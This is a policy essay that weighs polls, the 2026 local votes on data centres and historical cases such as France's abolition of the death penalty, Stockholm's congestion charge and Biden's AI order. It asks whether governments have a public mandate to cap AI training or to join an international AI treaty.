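Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models. In September 2026 he launched a nonprofit, Who Decides, to help organisations that Democrats already trust develop their own AI agendas. It had raised $10 million by then and aims to reach $30 million before the 2028 election.

His organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, and that half thought AI was moving too fast. But when the pollster gave them a list of 13 issues they might care about, AI came last.

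That combination weakens any claim to a mandate, because an official who ignores a view that voters hold but rank last will probably lose few votes over it. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) compares this to gun laws. A majority of Americans have wanted stricter ones for decades, and close to 90% support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. Bores told Fortune that on Medicare most voters have "an answer key in their head", whereas on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". He meant this as an opportunity, but it also implies that many of the opinions in the polls are not yet firm.

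Low salience is hard to measure. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October with funding from OpenAI. TrueDot asked a random half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two halves of the same sample.

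Exit polls show the same sensitivity. In an NBC News poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but only 23% called them crucial. In the same poll, 90% counted government corruption as a factor and 89% counted the cost of living. When TrueDot asked people to name the most important issue in their vote, 3% named data centres.

Ranking issues separately may understate how much people care about AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters experience AI and the cost of living as a single threat, because they see AI as a new tool for a system already rigged for the elite. If so, some of the people who told pollsters that prices mattered most were partly thinking about AI. AI would then affect elections more than the rankings suggest, but that wouldn't make those voters supporters of a compute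 cap, because they are worried about their wages and bills.

### What an election can reveal about one policy

Robert Dahl, who argued against rule by experts, was just as sceptical of politicians who claim to know what voters meant. "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990) opens on election night in 1980, when George Bush, the new vice-president-elect, called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. Reagan had won just under 51% of the vote. In exit polls, his voters' most common reason was that it was time for a change, and only about one in ten said they had chosen him because he was a real conservative.

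Dahl accepted that an election gives the winner lawful authority to govern, but denied that it shows which of the winner's policies a majority wants. A vote for a candidate is one choice about many things at once, and the ballot doesn't record the reason. Suppose a candidate promises a moratorium on data centres, cheaper insulin and lower property taxes. If each promise attracts a different fifth of the electorate, and those voters care about nothing else, the candidate wins 60% of the vote even if four in five voters dislike each promise.

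Bores's defeat supports Dahl's caution. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan after running on AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against him. Public First Action, which had $20 million from Anthropic, supported him. This was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Earlier in the race, both sides shared their own polls with a reporter. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes starkly different results, so there is good reason to check who paid for any poll about AI.

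Before the Manhattan Democratic primary, Public First chair Brad Carson argued that even a very narrow defeat would prove political support for regulating AI. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* also reports that he warned against reading too much into the result, since other issues might affect it. His warning was the better argument, because neither a win nor a loss would have shown whether Manhattan Democrats wanted AI regulation.

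The same caution applies to the candidates who won in November. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data centres. Hers is the stronger claim to a mandate because she made a specific promise that voters could know about. But according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), her halt would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Even if all her voters had supported her because of the halt, they would not have expressed a view on how powerful AI should become.

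### The votes of 3 November 2026

Dahl's main objection doesn't apply to a ballot measure, which puts one question to voters and counts the answers. On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local questions about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, counts 41 measures, of which the restrictive side won 40. Lundry's separate tracker counts 47 measures and 46 restrictive wins. Much of the difference comes from Maine, where Lundry includes seven pauses and Ballotpedia three six-month moratoriums. Both record the same exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

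Most of the results were lopsided. The restrictive side won 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes across Lundry's 47 measures, but its share depended on what each measure did.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
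| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions for a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Voters were most decisive about specific local projects. The Ohio city of Wilmington rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot, and about 80% of voters overturned it, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

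People mostly gave reasons that concerned their own households or areas. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, followed by AI harms and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, who found that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. It also traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups had fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site.

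Campaigners are entitled to count the 15% who worried most about AI harms as a real constituency, but this group is a minority.

Annenberg interviewed nearly the same people twice, so its surveys separate opinion on data centres from opinion on AI more cleanly. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Meanwhile, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who wanted more regulation went from 65% to 68%. Both of these changes are small enough to be chance, so growing alarm about AI doesn't explain the rise in opposition to data centres.

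The results also depend heavily on how close the data centre would be. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centres in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, while voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole. Someone who votes to keep a data centre out of her town may be content for another town to have one, and more local votes would not show whether she is.

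The towns that voted were also not a representative sample of the country. More than half the measures began with citizens' petitions, which people mostly organise where a developer has made them angry. The 260,000 votes are also few by national standards, equal to about 0.2% of the roughly 110 million cast in the 2022 midterms.

### What Grove City's voters authorised

Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, passed Issue 28 with 55% of the vote. The measure requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These projects must also meet enforceable standards for their effect on the community.

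Issue 28 gives Grove City's voters the right to decide on large projects. It doesn't ban data centres, and voters could approve one next year. It also covers warehouses and factories that exceed the same limits. It doesn't apply outside the city, where a developer could put up the same building.

It also does not limit what a company does with the computers inside a data centre. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, on roughly 2,000 chips over about two months. With servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 3 megawatts. A building that stayed just under 20 megawatts could hold about seven times as many chips and perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in the same time. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations. A company could therefore put a small data centre in Grove City without asking the voters and train a model there that the bill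 would prohibit.

Even a much stricter local measure would be a poor substitute for a national cap. Grove City's voters are entitled to decide what happens to their city's land and water, but they can't authorise a limit on a laboratory in California. A cap would also bind people in thousands of places that held no vote.

Local votes could still slow AI down. Meta's planned site in Piqua would draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, seventy times Grove City's limit, and companies can train models far beyond DeepSeek's at sites of that size. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If those states do restrict them, companies will have less computing power than they planned, whether or not anybody voted for that. But a town that blocks a data centre to protect its electricity bills has not voted on AI policy.

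Grove City did endorse the principle that the people affected should have a say, and voters and campaigners agree on that. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Bores's poll found that people also want a say over AI as a whole. But people who want a say could still use it to vote against a cap.

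### Repeated answers as evidence

Casar thinks people will look back on the revolt against data centres as the "early tremor" of a much bigger upheaval over AI. This forecast could turn out to be right, but a stronger case for acting on the poll and vote results doesn't depend on any forecast or on calling the results a mandate.

Members of Congress already have the authority to pass laws. On this view, they need evidence of what the public wants, and that evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Voters decided against data centres in all six local measures earlier in 2026, and in 46 of 47 in November. CBS News found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. AP-NORC, Pew and Fox News, polling at different times in 2026, each found that a majority thought AI was moving too fast and no more than 8% thought it was moving too slowly.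 A legislator who dismissed all this because no single result was conclusive would still have to judge the public's wishes from some other source, and lobbyists would readily provide one.

Abbott evidently saw it this way. On 21 September, six weeks before the election he lost, he told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits.

Dahl's argument still allows politicians to cite public opinion. He objected to politicians who say the voters have ordered a policy, because that claim is usually false and makes opponents look like enemies of the people. A senator who says "most people seem worried about this, I think they are right, and here is my bill" claims much less, and opponents can argue with her.

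How far she can go depends on what the evidence is about. Forty-six votes about land and electricity are stronger evidence than one, but only about land and electricity. People can also support AI safety without opposing data centres. Liz Shuler, the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said in October that "data centers will be built", in the same week that voters in Iowa and Ohio favoured safety measures by more than 70%.

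Public opinion on superintelligence is less settled than opinion on background checks for gun buyers. Polls have found very high support for background checks for decades, the proposal is specific, and most voters have heard the arguments against it. If Congress passed them tomorrow, few people would complain that the public had never agreed. Polls on superintelligence have found majorities of about 60% for only a year or so, and few respondents can have heard much about the drawbacks of a ban. Opinion might become as settled over time, and the best way to find out is to survey the same people repeatedly, as Annenberg does. So far individual answers are fairly unsteady. When Annenberg asked the same people about local data centres twice, four months apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.55, where 1 would mean that nobody had shifted relative to anybody else.

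The public agrees most clearly on milder measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, observed that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Independent standards could address both dangers, and a legislator who proposed them could fairly claim public support. She could claim it less confidently for a ban on superintelligence, and she would have to make her own case for capping training at 10^25 operations, because none of these polls asked about that number.

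## What happened when governments acted before the public agreed?

A legislator who capped AI training runs at 10^25 operations today would be acting before the public had a settled view of the idea. According to the durability version of the campaigners' argument, a later government would repeal the cap or stop enforcing it. Past decisions provide a rough test of that prediction.

France abolished the death penalty and Stockholm introduced a congestion charge, both against majority opinion. France later tried to impose a fuel tax that most people opposed. President Biden's AI order also has a reputation for going against public opinion, although most Americans liked it. Public pressure came before government action on genetically modified crops in Europe and state AI laws in the United States.

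### France and the death penalty

When François Mitterrand ran for president of France in 1981, his 110 published proposals included abolishing the death penalty. A poll in *Le Parisien* that January found 63% against abolition, according to Nathan's *1981 : l'abolition de la peine de mort*, a French school text. Mitterrand still said publicly that he opposed capital punishment. He won in May and made Robert Badinter, a lawyer who had fought to save clients from the guillotine, his justice minister. Parliament abolished the death penalty that autumn, by 363 votes to 117 in the National Assembly. Jacques Chirac, one of the leaders of the right, voted for abolition.

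French public opinion moved slowly after the country abolished the death penalty. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Many Regret Passing of the Guillotine* reported that 50% of French people thought abolition had not been a good step and 41% thought it had. Opponents of capital punishment first outnumbered supporters in 1999, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, an American research group. Two decades after abolition, 49% opposed bringing the death penalty back and 44% wanted to. That small lead was fragile, since The Local, a news site, cites a later Ipsos poll in which half the public still supported the death penalty.

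The law survived anyway. The right won parliamentary majorities in 1986 and 1993 and left it alone. A European human rights protocol that France ratified in 1986 made restoration harder, and in 2007, with Chirac as president, parliament wrote the ban into the constitution. Oxford Law Blogs' *The DPRU honours Robert Badinter (1928-2024)* reports that the British and Canadian parliaments both rejected several attempts to restore the death penalty while polls showed substantial majorities in favour of it.

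France's abolition of the death penalty shows that a measure can last for 45 years without a firm majority behind it. But Mitterrand had told voters what he would do, unlike a government that slips a compute cap into a spending bill. Abolition also changed very little for most people, since France had carried out its last execution in 1977. Oxford Law Blogs takes his re-election in 1988 as a sign that capital punishment was far from the most salient issue for voters. And no industry lost money from abolition, whereas a compute cap would give some very rich companies a reason to seek its repeal every year.

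### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm introduced its congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the inner city at busy times, despite the Social Democratic mayor's pledge before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls in the next term. The Social Democrats won, but they needed the Green Party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of the charge in return.

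Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, traced opinion on the charge through six surveys. Excluding "don't know" answers, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial. Negative newspaper articles outnumbered positive ones by 13 to 1. Opponents called for a referendum because they were confident of winning it, and the Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea because people could then vote for the party and against the charge. The politicians agreed to hold the vote after the trial.

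Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from January to July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30–50%. Support had reached 53% by April, and in September 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. At the same election, a centre-right alliance won both the national government and the city. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), the alliance's common platform had opposed the charge, but the alliance reinstated it permanently in 2007. Support was 65% by the end of that year and 68% in 2011, and by 2013 the former opponents had agreed to raise the fee substantially.

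The government had two reasons to keep the charge. Every national party had promised in advance to respect the referendum, and the charge raised money, which the government earmarked for a new bypass as part of a deal worth about €10 billion. The referendum result was less clear than it looked. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and counting those gives a majority against the charge. But those votes had no legal force, and they were held only in municipalities where polls already showed a majority against it.

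Why people changed their minds matters for AI. The most popular explanation, given by the campaign group Transport & Environment, is that people came to support the charge once they could see its benefits. The group's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* contrasts Stockholm with Edinburgh, where people voted before any charge was introduced and a clear majority rejected it.

Eliasson's surveys don't fit this explanation well. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006 and was back to about its 2004 level by 2010, but support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point among people who thought the charge had no effect, and rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid it often. Eliasson suggests that people resist change in either direction, so a fee stops feeling like a loss once it is normal. He also thinks people judge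 an unfamiliar policy by comparing it with a familiar one, and that Stockholmers went from comparing the charge with taxes to comparing it with environmental protection. He admits that no single explanation is conclusive.

If Transport & Environment is right, a trial moratorium on AI would not win people over, because they can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen. Eliasson's view suggests that a moratorium might gain support simply by staying in force. The Stockholm surveys favour Eliasson, but they concern one city's toll and are weak evidence of how people would react to a halt in AI development.

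### The yellow vests

France has taxed the carbon in fuel since 2014. Emmanuel Macron's government planned to raise the rate from €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide to €86.20 in 2022, according to the economists Douenne and Fabre. The next step, due in January 2019, would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel, or a little over €3 to a 50-litre tank. The planned rise coincided with a 25% increase in fuel prices, according to OFCE, a Paris economic research institute.

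In November 2018, French protesters in yellow vests began blocking roads over a fuel tax increase. Three weekends of damage and violence followed. Detrick (2018) reported on 4 December, in *Violent Protests Force Emmanuel Macron to Back Down on Fuel Tax*, that the prime minister had promised "gestures of appeasement". Within days the government had cancelled the increase.

This is the best case for the durability version, because the public stopped the measure without an election or a new government. It also shows how little a manifesto promise can protect a policy. Macron's 2017 programme had proposed a carbon price of €100 by 2030, just as Mitterrand's had proposed abolition. But the protesters defeated only the increase, and the government kept the existing tax at €44.60 for years. This is roughly what Eliasson's explanation would predict, since people had already got used to paying that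 rate.

Douenne and Fabre (2022) surveyed a representative sample after the protests and found that most people would reject a carbon tax even if the government paid the revenue back in equal shares to every adult. Respondents overestimated how much they would lose and wrongly thought the policy would be hardest on the poor. Giving some of them accurate information changed their beliefs only slightly, since opponents tended to dismiss good news about the tax. Because the survey took place after the protests, it can't show whether distrust caused the revolt or resulted from it. Either way, if a government waits until people are angry to explain a policy, few of them will probably listen.

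The French had not turned against climate policy in general. The Paris School of Economics' *What climate policies do the French support?* reports wide approval for a tax on aviation fuel.

### Biden's order on AI

Few people had been asking for an executive order on AI when President Biden signed one on 30 October 2023, but polls found broad support for it. In the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a poll of 1,132 registered voters, 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it. The institute wants stricter AI rules, but the commercial pollster Ipsos found similar results. Its *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans backed standards for testing whether AI systems are safe.

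Although the order was popular, Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. It was one of nearly 80 Biden-era actions he cancelled that day, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). TIME had pointed out that the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order went against public opinion, since 75% of both Republicans and Democrats in a June 2024 poll preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first.

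Campaigners can fairly reply that people who approve of a policy in a poll won't necessarily organize or vote to defend it, and that Trump lost nothing by ignoring them. But a mass movement probably would not have saved Biden's AI order. Trump also cancelled Biden's main climate orders on his first day, even though climate policy had one of the century's largest protest movements behind it. A president who has campaigned against an order and can undo it with a signature will usually do so.

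Part of the policy later came back. In May 2026, *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in which 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% did not. In June, Trump asked companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary, and traces an earlier draft of the order partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had called too dangerous to release publicly. Another order and an accord with the industry followed in September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The polls may have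 helped bring the policy back, but Mythos seems to have mattered more.

### When the public pushed first

In the mid-1990s few Europeans knew or cared about genetically modified (GM) crops. Then, in March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the first large shipments of GM crops arrived in Europe that year. Environmental groups campaigned, newspapers wrote about "Frankenfoods", and between 1996 and 1999 the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the big British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block any new approvals.

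Ministers imposed this moratorium without passing a law, by no longer approving applications. They resumed approvals in 2004, after the EU had adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. Yet in 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, against more than 70 million in the United States. The halt lasted five years, but most of its effect continued because shops still thought customers didn't want GM food and many governments still refused to let farmers grow GM crops.

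It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. Their protests were mostly small, and mad cow disease had already damaged trust in food regulators. Consumers could also easily avoid GM food by buying ordinary food at much the same price.

In the second case, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. American reporters called the provision an "AI moratorium", though it would not have restricted AI development. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the provision, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media led a coalition against the ban, and some of its poll questions were leading. For example, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

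The White House and the leaders of both chambers initially backed the ban. The AP reports that conservatives then turned against it, and that the activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Money was also a factor, because Ted Cruz had tied the ban to federal grants to meet the Senate's rules for budget bills. Axios (2025) reports that groups warned states they might lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund. On 1 July, after a five-year compromise had collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Cruz voted with the majority, so the margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it.

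The victory has held in Congress but not entirely outside it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. By then Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. A bipartisan House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state laws for three years, but one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. None of the main attempts to override state laws over the past year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency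 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Cost, benefit and the chance to think again

| Decision | Cost that ordinary people noticed | Benefit they could see | How easy it was to undo | Later chance to vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French abolition of the death penalty, 1981 | Almost none | Little | Hard, and harder after 2007 | General elections only | Still in force |
| Stockholm congestion charge, 2006 | A fee for each crossing at busy times | Shorter queues within weeks | Easy, since the trial had an end date | A referendum after the trial | Permanent since 2007 |
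| French fuel tax increase, planned for 2019 | More to pay at every fill-up | None | Easy | No national election until 2022 | Cancelled before it began |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | None | Little | Very easy | The 2024 election, in which AI hardly figured | Revoked after 15 months |
| European halt on GM approvals, 1999 | Very little | Food that people trusted more | Easy on paper | General elections only | Ended in 2004, but few GM crops since |
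| Senate vote to drop the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | None | State protections stayed in place | Easy for a later Congress | The 2026 midterms | No federal ban by late November 2026 |

In these cases, a policy's survival was more closely related to what it cost people than to public opinion. Most French people disliked the abolition of the death penalty, but it cost them nothing and it survived. The fuel tax increase would have added a few euros a tank for drivers who were already short of money, and it lasted about three weeks once they organised. Stockholm's drivers also had to pay, but the charge began as a trial with an end date, and they got quicker journeys in return.

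For AI, this suggests that a measure's details matter more than whether people call it drastic. A moratorium on training new models would deprive people of products that don't exist yet, which they seldom miss. It might last as quietly as abolition did, at least until voters heard of a medicine it had delayed. If a law also took away tools people use at work, they would feel the loss from the first day, as they did with the fuel tax. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would outlaw some existing models, may be closer to the fuel tax.

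A measure that is easy to undo may win more trust. Stockholm's charge had the weakest protection of the six at the start, since it would have ended unless a vote kept it. But its opponents knew they would soon have a chance to end it, and their leaders had agreed to accept the result. None of the other five came with a vote on the measure itself.

The timing of such a vote can decide its result. Eliasson found that support was lowest just before the congestion charge began, when people had heard about the costs but not yet seen the benefits. Edinburgh voted at that point. Opponents of a moratorium could reasonably complain that a government biases the vote by waiting until people are used to the measure. Supporters could answer that voting beforehand biases it the other way, and that people who have lived under the measure at least know what they are voting on.

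### Missing mandates and lost elections

The French fuel tax and Biden's AI order both failed, but only the fuel tax is good evidence for the durability version of the legitimacy argument. The French government gave up its planned tax because the public rebelled. Biden's order faced no such rebellion and ended because a new president had promised to cancel it.

If Congress had passed Biden's reporting rules as a statute, Trump would have needed a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to repeal them. Those votes can be hard to win even for a party that controls both chambers, as when Trump's allies failed to override state AI laws.

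Abolition and the congestion charge are harder for the durability version to explain, because both survived after their opponents took power. The campaigners' best response is to revise their claim and say that a law's survival depends on how much its opponents would lose by repealing it when they get the chance, whatever the public thought when it passed. To repeal the congestion charge, Stockholm's new leaders would have had to defy a referendum and give up its revenue. Trump risked almost nothing by cancelling an order that few voters remembered.

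Douenne and Fabre's results suggest that a government which adopted a compute cap first would need to start building support before any backlash.

### Do people accept the procedure or the result?

Campaigners who want a mandate often assume that people will accept a decision they dislike if the government made it in the right way, and psychologists have found a good deal to support this. In the 1980s Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept the outcome, even when they lost. But this finding may not apply to a compute cap, which would bind everybody, unlike a traffic stop, where one official makes a decision about one person.

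*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of Swedish experiments on decisions of the second kind, most of them with high school students. In 18 of the 27 main experiments, participants read about a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and said whether they wanted it. They then learned what the decision was and who had made it, such as politicians, expert officials or citizens in a referendum.

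The other nine experiments used real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each and had them choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. They randomly assigned the method of deciding. In one experiment they made some classes vote a second time, openly favouring the side that had lost. Afterwards the students rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

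Whether people accepted a decision depended mostly on whether they had got what they wanted, and little on who decided or how. People did care about fairness, but a government's choice of procedure affects acceptance only by changing how fair people think the decision is, which then changes how willing they are to accept it. Some of the effect is lost at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a referendum raises people's rating of a decision's fairness by 0.3 points compared with a council vote, and each extra point of fairness raises their willingness to accept it by 0.4. The referendum then raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. People who lose also tend to rate the same procedure as less fair than winners do, so it does less to reconcile them to the result.

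People can want a particular result for unselfish reasons. The losing voters could be students who had voted for Doctors Without Borders or students who had wanted the party.

The students' age is a weakness, but Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found much the same in two survey experiments with the general population. A favourable result mattered far more to people than having had influence over it. Another survey experiment, led by Esaiasson, was a little more encouraging for politicians, who gained more acceptance by listening to people and explaining themselves than by following the majority. Even so, people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that the politicians had listened. In *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023) add that the period after a decision deserves more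 attention. They use school closures to study how a government might make a painful decision more acceptable after taking it, for instance by how it announces and explains the decision and whether it lets people respond.

If these results carry over to AI, a referendum on a moratorium would do little to reconcile the losers to it, such as a patient who thinks it has delayed her treatment or an engineer who has lost his job. That weakens one practical reason for seeking a mandate, but not the moral one, since the experiments measure only whether people see a decision as legitimate. They also measure opinion soon after a decision, when most of Eliasson's Stockholmers still opposed the charge. And they don't test how a referendum affects politicians. Stockholm's may have mattered mainly because party leaders had promised to obey it, whether or not it reconciled the drivers who lost.

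### What six cases cannot show

These cases are not a random sample, and adding one or two others would change the conclusions they support. Julia Gillard, Australia's prime minister, promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, then introduced a carbon price in 2012. Tony Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed it the next year. Stockholm's charge also followed a broken promise, but Australia held no trial or referendum, and the policy's opponents kept their word. With Australia in place of Stockholm, the cases would support the durability version of the argument much more strongly.

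American Prohibition suggests that a strong democratic mandate does not guarantee a lasting policy. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified the constitutional amendment that banned the sale of alcohol, but the country repealed it less than 14 years after it took effect.

Famous cases are also unusual: people remember France's abolition because it lasted against the odds, and have mostly forgotten unpopular measures that a later government dropped. The polls are hard to compare because the Stockholm series repeats one question over seven years, while the evidence on Biden's order comes from surveys taken soon after he signed it. None of the six measures required people to give up the future benefits of a technology that many of them already used every day.

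A better test would follow a large set of laws from the day they passed. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did this for US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and found that a programme was at greater risk when the party make-up of Congress differed from when the programme was created. Their result fits the fate of Biden's order, but they tracked parties, not public opinion. A proper test of the durability version would also need to include what the public thought of each programme when it began.

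## Whose mandate would an international treaty need?

A compute cap in one country would not stop companies in another. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause would last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. PauseAI also asks for a binding treaty and rejects a unilateral pause. A treaty needs agreement between governments and authority within each country, and it would affect billions of people who have no vote in any of the countries that matter most.

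### How a treaty gets its authority

Governments negotiate and sign treaties, but for most major treaties, signing doesn't bind a state to the terms. Each state must first ratify the treaty under its own rules. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those that have joined. Under international law, its authority comes from the consent of states, whether or not their people agreed.

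Countries have different rules for ratifying treaties. The British government can ratify most treaties unless the House of Commons votes against it. In China, the decision belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, whose members are not elected by ordinary citizens. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 vote. Senators from the 17 least populous states could do that while representing about 7% of Americans. A president can instead ask both houses of Congress for simple majorities, as Bill Clinton did for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993.

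Most treaties need ordinary laws before they affect anyone inside a country. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply it to American companies. A treaty cap on AI training would apply to a laboratory in California in much the same way. A government that agreed to such a cap would therefore still have to show who authorised it at home.

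### The deal abroad and the deal at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes such negotiations as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level and with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups at the other, and an agreement has to be acceptable at both.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra spending or tax cuts worth 1% of national income, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices, which Congress had refused to do. The three governments kept nearly all of these promises. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant but privately wanted the stimulus, and foreign pressure helped him get it past his finance ministry and the banks. Putnam concluded that the deal needed both foreign pressure and a powerful minority inside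 each government that already favoured the policy.

If an AI treaty worked like Bonn, it would need determined allies in each government, but not majority public support beforehand. However, ending oil price controls was an old idea with known consequences, and a halt to advanced AI would be a much bigger step. Bonn is good evidence about how a deal becomes possible, but it does little to establish whether anybody had the right to make it.

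Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's *win-set*. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could ratify any training cap between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and the United States any cap between 10^25 and 10^27. They could settle on anything from 10^25 to 10^26. Now suppose the Senate's two-thirds rule means nothing below 10^26 would pass. The only deal left is the one the Americans like best. If the senators insisted on a slightly higher cap, no deal would be possible. A hard-to-please legislature therefore helps a negotiator up to a point. American diplomats used this in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that a new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

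A leader can also break a promise without meaning to, because people at home refuse to ratify it. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection* and notes that the American system makes it more likely, so other countries are warier of dealing with the United States. China would have a practical reason to want evidence of American support for an AI treaty before making concessions.

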